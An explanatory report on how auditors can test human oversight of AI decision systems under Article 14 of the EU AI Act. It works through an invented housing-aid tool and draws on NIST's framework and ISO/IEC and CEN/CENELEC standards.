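# Auditing human oversight of AI systems: what standards require and what tests can show

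## What human oversight is and what an audit examines

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned task of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Public offices and companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and lawmakers increasingly want a person, the overseer, to stand between the system's output and the people it affects. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, the classes of system subject to the Act's main product requirements. An audit of human oversight examines whether overseers can do what the law assumes they can.

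Researchers' definitions of human oversight differ mostly in emphasis. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or its effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that oversight is deliberate, meaning that somebody has to give a person the role and train them for it. A clerk who happens to notice an odd result is not exercising oversight in this sense.

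### An invented example: the housing-aid system

Suppose a city office pays housing aid to people who cannot cover their rent. It has bought an AI tool from a software company that reads each application and recommends granting or refusing the aid. The tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month. Of these, 500 are wrong, and nobody at the office knows which. An officer sees every recommendation and can accept or change it.

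The officers are the overseers. The company is the provider, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The office is the deployer, because it uses the tool under its own authority, and each applicant is an affected person.

A wrong refusal can affect several rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union at once. One is the right to social security and social assistance, where the Charter explicitly mentions housing assistance. If the tool refuses people with foreign names more often than their circumstances warrant, it also infringes the right to non-discrimination. The right to data protection applies because the tool uses income records and family details. The right to good administration includes a hearing before an adverse decision and reasons for it afterwards. The Charter's article on good administration binds the EU's own institutions, but a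 city office owes much the same under general principles of law and national rules. The right to an effective remedy means that a court can correct a wrong refusal, but this is hard to obtain if nobody can reconstruct why the office refused.

### Override, explanation and intervention

An override replaces the system's output with the overseer's own decision, as when an officer grants aid that the tool recommended refusing. An explanation is information about how the system works or why it produced an output, and its purpose here is to help the overseer judge that output. Intervention is broader than override and covers any action by an overseer that changes what the system does or what follows from its output, up to stopping the system altogether. A stop should leave the system in a safe state, in which it does no further harm. A housing tool that halts midway through a payment run and leaves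 half the tenants unpaid is not in a safe state.

Any of these features can be present without protecting anyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, collected real cases of this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

Its example of overrides comes from Poland, where the public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories. The category determined how much support a person got. Client advisors had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to use it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

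The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment on explanations in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written case descriptions. Some descriptions came with a machine recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to read, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate.

In one example of failed intervention, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, who was there to take over when necessary, was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction impaired her ability to act in time. It also faulted Uber for a design that did little to ensure she was overseeing the car.

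### Four conditions for effective oversight

Oversight fails for different reasons in different cases, and Sterz and colleagues offer a way to sort these failures. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they are able to carry out that action, they know about both the risk and the action, and they want to act. Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from this and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met.

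Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or overseer input that the workplace ignores.

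Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring part of epistemic access into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. In the housing office, a decisive payslip might be in a database that officers cannot open or behind a tab that nobody clicks, or an officer might mistake a one-off bonus for regular income. All three failures leave the same evidence, an accepted wrong recommendation, but they need quite different fixes.

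Self-control means the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The Tempe driver is at least partly an example of this.

An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to the interests of others. Malice is the extreme failure, but an institution can produce ordinary failures without anyone being malicious. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and the discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions,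 concedes that designers may be unable to keep out people with conflicting interests, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an organization that withholds real power or knowledge from its overseers cannot fairly blame them for errors they fail to stop. Some evidence suggests that overseers feel this themselves. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice.

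The definitions use words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because different settings need different amounts. An auditor therefore has to decide how much is enough, or find a law or standard that specifies it. The conditions also change when others restate them. The EDPS replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as operators being able to override when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis towards authority, and an auditor who worked only from the EDPS list could easily forget to ask whether officers are tired.

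Different evidence bears on each condition:

| Condition | Question in the housing office | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Does a changed recommendation change the letter and the payment? May an officer change one freely? | Functional tests of the tool; job descriptions; interviews about pressure from managers |
| Epistemic access | Can an officer tell a wrong recommendation from a right one with what is on the screen? | Planted-error tests, which mix deliberately wrong outputs with right ones; tests of explanations; training records, more weakly |
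| Self-control | Does an officer have time and attention for the last case of the day? | Review times in operating logs; workload figures; observation |
| Fitting intentions | Do officers want to find errors, and does the office reward them for it? | Interviews; performance targets; complaints from applicants |

The rows overlap. An officer who misses a planted error may have lacked information, attention or the will to look, and an auditor can't tell which from the miss alone. Intentions are probably the hardest to test, because officers who know about a test will try harder than usual.

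### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Sterz and colleagues use a definition from psychology, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an officer might read the system's recommendation when she should have read the file.

Officers have reasons other than laziness to accept every output. The housing tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, so an officer who accepts everything is right 95 per cent of the time, saves hours of work, and in an ordinary week faces no penalty for it. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to attend to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. People may therefore oversee a tool less well as it becomes more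 reliable. The EDPS argues that if officers accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, even if the organisation chart includes a human reviewer.

The opposite error exists too. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override outputs that were right.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

In the housing office, an officer must approve every decision before it goes out. This gives the best chance of catching a wrong refusal before it hurts anyone, but reviewing 10,000 recommendations a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours.

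The office could instead let the tool issue decisions by itself while a supervisor monitors it and steps in when, for example, refusals suddenly double. She would catch a breakdown quickly but miss most individual errors. Alternatively, officers could review decisions afterwards. That is too late for a tenant who has already lost the flat, but the office can discover that the tool refuses one group too often only by looking at many decisions together.

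An organisation can combine these, and Gaube and colleagues think it often must. Their framework separates the task (here, deciding on aid) from the oversight of the task, and describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The loop runs in at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight follows the system's behaviour over time and may end in retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An officer who sees the tool misread the same type of payslip every week can correct each case, but someone in another layer has to get the tool fixed. An audit of the officers alone would not show whether this happens.

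### Handover, error detection and synergy

Sterz and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by the overseer's situation. Gaube and colleagues define it as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve it.

Handover means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The housing officers would need to be able to decide cases during an outage, or when the tool passes on a file because an applicant's declared income conflicts with the records. Error detection is more demanding, because officers must recognise wrong outputs that the tool presents as normal and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires officers to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged, well enough that they and the tool together do better than either would alone.

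Officers can catch most of the tool's errors and still increase the total number of wrong decisions. Suppose they correct 300 of the 500 wrong recommendations, leaving 200, but also overturn 5 per cent of the 9,500 right ones. Because the tool only grants or refuses, each of those reversals creates a new error, 475 in all. The office then makes 675 wrong decisions a month, against 500 if it had followed every recommendation. With 300 corrections, oversight lowers the total only if officers overturn fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the right recommendations (300 divided by 9,500).

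At 1 per cent, the total falls to 295 errors. Even this is synergy only if officers working without the tool would make more than 295 errors on the same cases, and few offices will know how many they would make. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, therefore includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system.

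### What an audit is

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges from it how far the audit criteria are met. Audit criteria are the requirements the auditor checks against, which may come from a law, a standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Audit evidence consists of verifiable records, statements and other information relevant to those criteria. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria.

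Suppose one criterion is that officers can override the tool in any case. An auditor changes 40 refusals to grants in a test copy and traces each one through to the resulting letter. Of the 40 letters, 37 grant the aid and three still give the original refusal. The 40 traces are the evidence, and the finding is a nonconformity, or "non-compliance" if the criterion is a legal one. Auditors nearly always work from samples like this, which limits what a good result proves. Even if all 40 letters had granted the aid, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with an override that fails about 7 times in 100.

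ISO distinguishes audits by who conducts them. In an internal (first-party) audit, the organisation examines itself, as when the city's audit department audits the housing office. In a customer (second-party) audit, a party with an interest in the organisation examines it. For example, the office might audit the company that sold it the tool. Certification bodies and public authorities conduct independent (third-party) audits. Internal auditors should also be independent of the activity they examine where practicable.

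Audits also differ in what they examine. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), known as 42001, is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its work with AI, and its certificates apply to the organisation. A product assessment checks a particular AI system against requirements for that system. The third part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards bodies, covers human oversight and addresses mainly those who put AI systems on the market. The software company could hold a certificate even though the override in its housing tool fails, and the tool could pass every product test but be used in an office where officers have forty seconds a case.

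Someone has to examine oversight where it happens, but how to do this is contested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to experiments with overseers at work. Checklists are cheap, but a system can tick a box such as "there is a stop button" without being overseen effectively. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they are expensive and their results may not apply to other workplaces. The paper suggests combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. The Polish case is a problem for this proposal, because the employment services could have answered with a clear yes when asked whether client advisors had the authority to override the algorithm, and that answer would not have prompted an experiment.

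## What the law and the technical standards require an overseer to be able to do

In the European Union, the main criteria for auditing human oversight of a high-risk AI system come from Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do. The article sets no thresholds for how well oversight must work, such as the share of wrong recommendations overseers must catch, the minutes they need for each case, or how quickly a stop must take effect. Technical standards may set some of these thresholds, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have released a draft on human oversight for comment.

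### The duty to design for oversight

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design and develop the system, including its user interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used for its intended purpose and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Officers who approve fifty of the housing tool's recommendations at once, for example, are misusing it in a way any provider could have foreseen.

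Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. The software company might build a screen that blocks a refusal until the officer has opened the payslips, and tell the office to cap the number of cases per officer.

The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before it puts the system on the market. If its manual says only that customers should "ensure appropriate human review", an auditor can arguably record a finding against the provider, even if this office reviews well. But the article allows "either one or both" types of measure, so a provider can try to pass most of the work to its customers.

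### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 names five abilities, lettered (a) to (e), that the system must give its overseers.

Ability (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, in order to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. If the housing tool does badly with self-employed applicants, officers need to know this beforehand. They also need a way to notice if the tool starts doing badly with students.

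Under (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers, as the housing tool does.

Ability (c) is to interpret the output correctly. If the tool prints "0.8" beside a refusal, an officer has to know whether this means an 80 per cent chance that the applicant is ineligible or just a score for sorting files. (The affected person's own right to an explanation is in Article 86.)

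Ability (d) is to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not define these verbs. On a natural reading, an officer disregards a recommendation by deciding the case without it, overrides it by replacing it with her own decision, and reverses it by undoing a decision that has already taken effect. The tool might support the first two but have no way to recall a refusal letter. The words "in any particular situation" also matter for an audit, because an override that works only at certain hours, or only with a manager's password, does not cover every situation.

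Finally, under (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five. A provider could use it to argue that a tool which only makes recommendations needs no stop button, because officers can ignore it. That argument is plausible for a tool that ranks files, but much less so if the housing tool also starts the monthly payment run.

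The list covers the four conditions for effective oversight unevenly. Abilities (a) to (c) concern what overseers know, and (d) and (e) concern their power to act. Only (b) relates to attention, and none addresses whether overseers want to find errors. An auditor who wants to examine fatigue or motivation has to rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, or on the deployer's duties.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

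Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Most of the protection comes from requiring the two reviewers to work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, 4 per cent of false matches get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the figure stays at 20 per cent. In practice it will probably fall between the two, even when the reviewers work in different rooms, because a blurred image can mislead both.

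The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption is not automatic, so an auditor at a border post would ask which law grants it. But it covers some of the settings where a false match can harm a person most.

### The deployer's duty and the dates

Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted and analysed in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Polish managers who forbade client advisors to override the jobseeker algorithm would have struggled to meet the authority requirement.

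"Support" is vaguer, but an auditor can partly assess it by comparing the time officers have with the time reviews take. If the housing office has 700 officer hours a month for 10,000 recommendations, each gets 4.2 minutes. If a careful review takes six minutes, officers can properly review only 7,000 cases. The Act does not explicitly make this a breach, but it would be hard to argue that the officers have the "necessary" support.

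These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU legislation listed in Annex I. Before December 2027, an auditor of the housing tool can use Article 14 as a benchmark but cannot report a breach of it.

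The company might argue that the duties don't apply because an officer makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and the provider makes this assessment itself. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here, because automation bias can give a merely "supporting" tool great influence over decisions, yet a provider that has classified its tool as low-risk doesn't have to provide the protections of Article 14.

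Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would narrow the gap. According to Mondaq, they treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. Popescu (2026) adds in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook* that the Commission looks at how people make decisions in practice, and that the label "human-in-the-loop" does not exempt a system. The exemption also excludes any Annex III system that profiles people, which is always high-risk, according to Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. A tool that evaluates applicants' finances very likely profiles them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the provider still makes the first assessment.

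### The draft European standard

CEN/CENELEC's draft, prEN 18229-3, is the third part of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. The British edition appeared on 30 July 2026 and the German one on 7 August. The draft was open to public comment in Germany until 7 October and can still change in response to comments. It gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the standards bodies adopt a final version and the Commission cites that version in the EU's Official Journal.

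The human oversight requirements have already moved within the EN 18229 series. The Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2025) listed logging, transparency and human oversight as the content of Part 1. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE still expected the oversight rules there (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). Part 1 is now titled "Logging". If a supplier claims to follow "EN 18229-1" on human oversight, an auditor should ask which document the supplier means.

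The full text costs from 105.20 euros in Germany, but the table of contents is free. The headings show which subjects the text covers, but not what the clauses require or which ones only give advice.

The clause on human oversight begins with risk management and has headings on identifying risk scenarios, on the "reaction timeframe", on selecting and documenting measures, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The reaction timeframe is a useful concept for an auditor, whatever the clause turns out to require. If the housing office prints its letters at six in the evening, an officer who notices a wrong refusal at five can still prevent the harm, but an alert the next morning comes too late. Another heading, "Overload and conflict", is the one in the table of contents closest to the case of the tired officer.

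The draft divides CEN/CENELEC's oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the housing office, these would roughly be officers rechecking last month's refusals, a supervisor acting on a warning that refusals have doubled, and a supervisor watching the figures all day. The office actually has an officer approve each decision before it goes out. This arrangement has no heading of its own, and it is unclear from the headings which of the three it falls under, if any.

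A separate group of headings covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including one on "Limitations on residual risk". If the limits are strict enough, they could restrain providers who want to leave most of the work to deployers. Another group covers disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition, which closely follow abilities (d) and (e). The option of not using the system has no separate heading. For remote biometric identification, the draft has one heading on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and another on mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent.

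The table below matches the five abilities to the draft by heading and adds a question an auditor could test in the housing office. The draft's Annex ZA contains the official mapping to the Act.

| Article 14(4) | Draft clauses with a matching heading | Testable question |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring measures; 6.1 Instructions for use | If refusals of self-employed applicants double in a test copy, does the supervisor notice before the letters go out? |
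| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | 5.5.1 Awareness of automation bias; 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias | Do officers wrongly refuse more applicants when the tool recommends refusal than when they decide the same files without it? |
| (c) Interpret the output | 5.6.1 Output interpretation support; 5.6.2 Training material | Can officers state correctly what the score beside a recommendation means and what it leaves out? |
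| (d) Not use, disregard, override or reverse | 5.7.2 Disregard; 5.7.3 Override; 5.7.4 Reverse | Can an officer decide a case without the tool, change a refusal before the letter goes out, and undo one afterwards? |
| (e) Intervene or stop | 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention measures; 5.7.5 Safe state transition | If an officer stops the tool halfway through a payment run, does every tenant still get the right amount exactly once? |

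The CEN/CENELEC draft is written mainly for providers, so it is of limited help with the table. The company can answer most of the questions for a test copy used by trained testers, but the answers to (a), (b) and (c) also depend on the office's own officers and their working day.

### Controllability and the transfer of control

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning, and calls it a technical prerequisite of human oversight. To be controllable, a system must present its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act on them. It must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which move it from one state to another.

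A state is a stage of the system's operation, such as "waiting for approval" or "sending payments". ISO/IEC recommend that each state mean something in the business process, last long enough for testers to examine it, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. These recommendations are easy to turn into audit questions, such as whether the housing tool's screen shows the difference between being idle and issuing payments. If it shows the same green light for both, a supervisor cannot know what a stop would interrupt.

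In a transfer of control, one controller releases the system's control points, which are the parts of the interface that accept instructions, and another takes them over. The transfer itself does not stop or correct anything. During an outage of the housing tool, the transfer would be complete once officers had the open files and the rights to decide them, even if they had not yet decided any.

ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources spent on it, such as time and energy, together with its effects on the surroundings. Transferring control also has a cost. If the office works 20 days a month, stopping the housing tool for a day might leave officers with about 500 cases to handle, which would take 50 hours at six minutes each. A supervisor who knows this may hesitate to press the button, even though it works.

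During a transfer of control, the system may be unable to detect whether a person has taken over, and the person may not know which payments the system has already sent. TS 8200 counts such uncertain states as unsafe. Its clauses on verification and validation cover functional and non-functional testing and retrospective validation, so it treats control as something engineers can test.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. To distinguish failure from danger, it gives the example of an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the repayment risk. According to TS 8200, the system has failed to operate as specified but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. This makes sense to an engineer who wants to know whether the system still responds to commands, but for a tenant, a wrongly refused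 application is the kind of consequence that Article 14 is meant to prevent. When a test report certifies a "safe state" under TS 8200, an auditor should therefore check whose unwanted consequences the testers considered.

The controller need not be a person either. ISO/IEC allow "another external agent", which could be software. The housing tool could satisfy the specification because a monitoring program can stop it, even though no officer can.

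ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), known as 42105, extends TS 8200 with guidance on human control and monitoring. It covers the whole life of a system and applies to all types of organisation, including deployers, whom the European draft addresses only secondarily. Because it describes what an organisation could do, an auditor can use it more easily as a source of questions than as a basis for findings of nonconformity. The draft went to a twelve-week ballot of ISO's members in November 2025, and the standard was in final production in June 2026. Anyone using it as a criterion should check for the published edition, because the wording may differ from the ballot draft.

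### What a duty to keep overseers "aware" can demand

Of the five abilities, awareness of automation bias is the most unusual for a law to require. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. A provider could try to comply by adding one sentence to the manual that warns officers not to trust the tool too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to do this and argue that it should not be enough.

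Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On one reading, this means a court should judge awareness measures by whether they work, so someone has to check that they do. It would also follow that if officers over-rely on the tool despite these measures, this can count as evidence that the provider has failed in its duty. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine.

Article 14(4)(b) applies only to the provider, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. Research traces the bias to the design of the interface, which the provider controls, but also to workload, training, accountability and the social environment, which the deployer largely controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore interpret the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained and supported people in the light of Article 14.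 They call this reading plausible, but do not claim that the text requires it.

The wording supports the first part of the argument well. Paragraph 4 introduces the five abilities as a way of implementing paragraphs 1 to 3, so awareness can naturally be read as a means to effective oversight. But the paragraph requires only that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware, and only as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Laux and Ruschemeier also complain that the Act limits measures against automation bias to raising awareness, which is hard to reconcile with their view that Article 14 already requires measures that make the bias less likely. If the complaint is right, a provider could meet (b) with good training on automation bias, even if the training didn't change anyone's decisions.

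The inference from bias to lack of awareness is weaker. An officer with forty seconds per case may know all about automation bias and still accept whatever the tool recommends because she has no time to do anything else. Her decisions show that oversight is ineffective, but not that she was unaware of the bias. An auditor who finds this pattern would do better to cite the general requirement of effective oversight, or the office's duty to provide support, than to argue about what the officer knew.

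Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the bias is difficult to prove. One wrong refusal that an officer accepted could be an ordinary mistake, so an auditor needs many decisions, and preferably a comparison, to show over-reliance. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 45 of 100 eligible applicants when the tool recommends refusal, while similar officers who see the same files without a recommendation refuse 15. The difference of 30 is evidence that the recommendation swayed the first group. Without the comparison, the 45 wrong refusals could be due to difficult files. Laux and Ruschemeier think such re-enactments will usually cost too much for a court case, and they expect courts to rely for now on psychologists, who could review the training material, the records and the time stamps of decisions.

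The comparison also assumes that somebody knows the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the problem with a hiring tool whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of men's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so women's rate is 75 per cent of men's. This is below the provider's threshold, but the employer may still consider the process fair, and the standard in EU non-discrimination law may differ from both the provider's and the employer's. With numbers this small, selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. Housing aid is easier in one respect, because income limits and household size settle many individual cases, but whether the tool treats groups fairly is as open to dispute as in hiring.

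Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about officers who override the tool too often. Article 14 names only over-reliance, so a provider could protect itself by designing the tool to encourage overrides, and applicants would suffer from the additional errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted some human error to preserve human autonomy. But Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim at minimising risks to fundamental rights, and an officer who wrongly refuses a tenant against the tool's advice harms those rights. A design that pushed officers to override indiscriminately would therefore be hard to defend under the same article.

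They recommend that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be the "gold standard". They doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies would be keen to prescribe such an expensive measure for every high-risk system. The 2026 draft has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", so the drafters have at least taken up the idea. CEN/CENELEC's table of contents places the clause on the same page as the clause on awareness and the start of the next subject, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure. The test's usefulness will depend largely on whether the provider may run it once with its own staff or has to involve people who work like the eventual overseers.

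Even if the housing office complied fully with the awareness duty, it could still breach data protection law, which already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet both Article 14(4)(b) and Article 26(2) and still be making automated decisions in this sense. If the housing officers are trained and have full authority but follow the tool in practically every case, an auditor should also examine the office under Article 22.

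## Evidence from documents: the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 certification

Auditors usually read documents before they test anything. At the housing office, they would start with the officers' job descriptions, the training plan, the instructions that came with the tool and the procedure for stopping it. Many organisations write such documents to follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US government agency, or the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001.

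ISO/IEC distinguish the information an organisation creates to operate from records, which are evidence of results achieved. A training plan is operating information, while a list of officers who took the course, with their test scores, is a record. An auditor who wants to know what happened needs the list, because the plan shows only what the office intended.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and NIST issues no certificate for it, so a supplier that claims to "follow NIST" is usually relying on its own assessment.

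NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture of the whole organisation. Under Map, the organisation establishes the context in which a system will work and the resulting risks. Under Measure, it analyses and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides which of them to treat, with what resources, and how to respond to incidents. In the housing office, an auditor would look for evidence of Govern in the city's general AI policy and of the other functions mostly in the file on the housing tool.

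Each function has categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes. Eight subcategories bear on oversight:

| Subcategory | Outcome | Record to ask for in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies and procedures define and differentiate roles for human-AI configurations and for oversight | Signed role descriptions that separate the officers who approve cases from the supervisor who may stop the tool, with a rota of who held each role |
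| Map 3.4 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents processes for operators' proficiency with the system | Each officer's score on questions about the tool's known weaknesses, with the date and pass mark |
| Map 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight | The report of a trial of the review procedure, including what the office changed afterwards |
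| Measure 2.8 | The organisation examines and documents risks to do with transparency and accountability | A risk assessment naming who answers for a wrong refusal, and an attempt to reconstruct several old refusals from the files |
| Measure 2.9 | The organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context | A validation report for the version in use, and a guide to what the score means in a housing-aid case |
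| Measure 3.3 | Users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and this feeds into evaluation metrics | The register of appeals, and error figures that include the successful ones |
| Manage 2.4 | The organisation has and applies mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and people understand their responsibilities | The report of a stop drill or a real stop, with names and times |
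| Manage 4.1 | The organisation carries out monitoring plans after deployment, including for appeal and override, incident response and recovery | Monthly reports showing overrides and appeals, and what the office did about them |

An office with a written review procedure has defined and documented its oversight, but Map 3.5 also requires it to assess the procedure, and a file containing only the procedure doesn't show that it has. The Playbook, NIST's companion collection of suggested actions, includes evaluating oversight practices for "validity and reliability", testing under conditions similar to deployment, and retesting after extensive changes. For high-stakes settings, NIST calls it vital to evaluate how effective the oversight procedures are before deployment.

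The Playbook entry on proficiency also helps auditors judge training records. NIST notes that experts who use an AI system, such as physicians, will probably not need to know data science. The difficulty is using the expertise they already have. A certificate from a general machine learning course is therefore weak evidence that a housing officer is proficient with the tool she uses. It would be more informative to know whether she can name the kinds of payslip it misreads.

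Manage 2.4 concerns stopping an AI system, and documents can sometimes support a finding on this without any test. NIST suggests setting thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, planning backups, reviewing the root causes after a stop, and setting criteria for returning the system to service. If the housing office's procedure requires a stop whenever the tool refuses more than 60 per cent of applicants in a day, and the monitoring reports show three such days in spring with no stop, the auditor has found a nonconformity with the office's own policy. If the procedure only told staff to stop the tool "in the event of serious problems", she would have no threshold to compare the reports with.

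This works only if somebody has made the framework an audit criterion. NIST state that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among the subcategories. If the housing office skipped Measure 3.3, an auditor can report a breach only if a contract, a law or the city's own policy commits the office to it. The commitment should also name the edition. NIST are revising version 1.0 and plan to update the Playbook afterwards, so a contract that cites only "the NIST AI RMF" may soon refer to different wording.

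### ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

An organisation can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, whose requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation determines its context, its role and the scope of its management system (clause 4), and top management sets a policy and assigns responsibilities (5). The organisation then plans how to assess and treat risks and how to assess impacts on people (6), provides resources, competence and documentation (7), and carries out the plans (8). It monitors the results through internal audits and management reviews (9) and corrects what went wrong (10).

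CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as a European standard in March 2026, but that approval alone does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Some of the definitions limit what an auditor can conclude about oversight. ISO/IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation realises its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the housing office plans for an officer to open every case before the letter goes out, and officers do so, the arrangement is effective in this sense. This measure of effectiveness covers Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks to people only if the office has made that aim part of its plan. ISO/IEC also note that a control, meaning a measure that maintains or modifies risk, may not have its intended or assumed effect.

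Annex A lists reference controls and Annex B explains how to implement them. The controls closest to human oversight fall into four groups:

- **Roles (A.3.2).** The organisation defines and allocates roles and responsibilities for AI. In the housing office, a document should name the supervisor who may stop the tool and her deputy.
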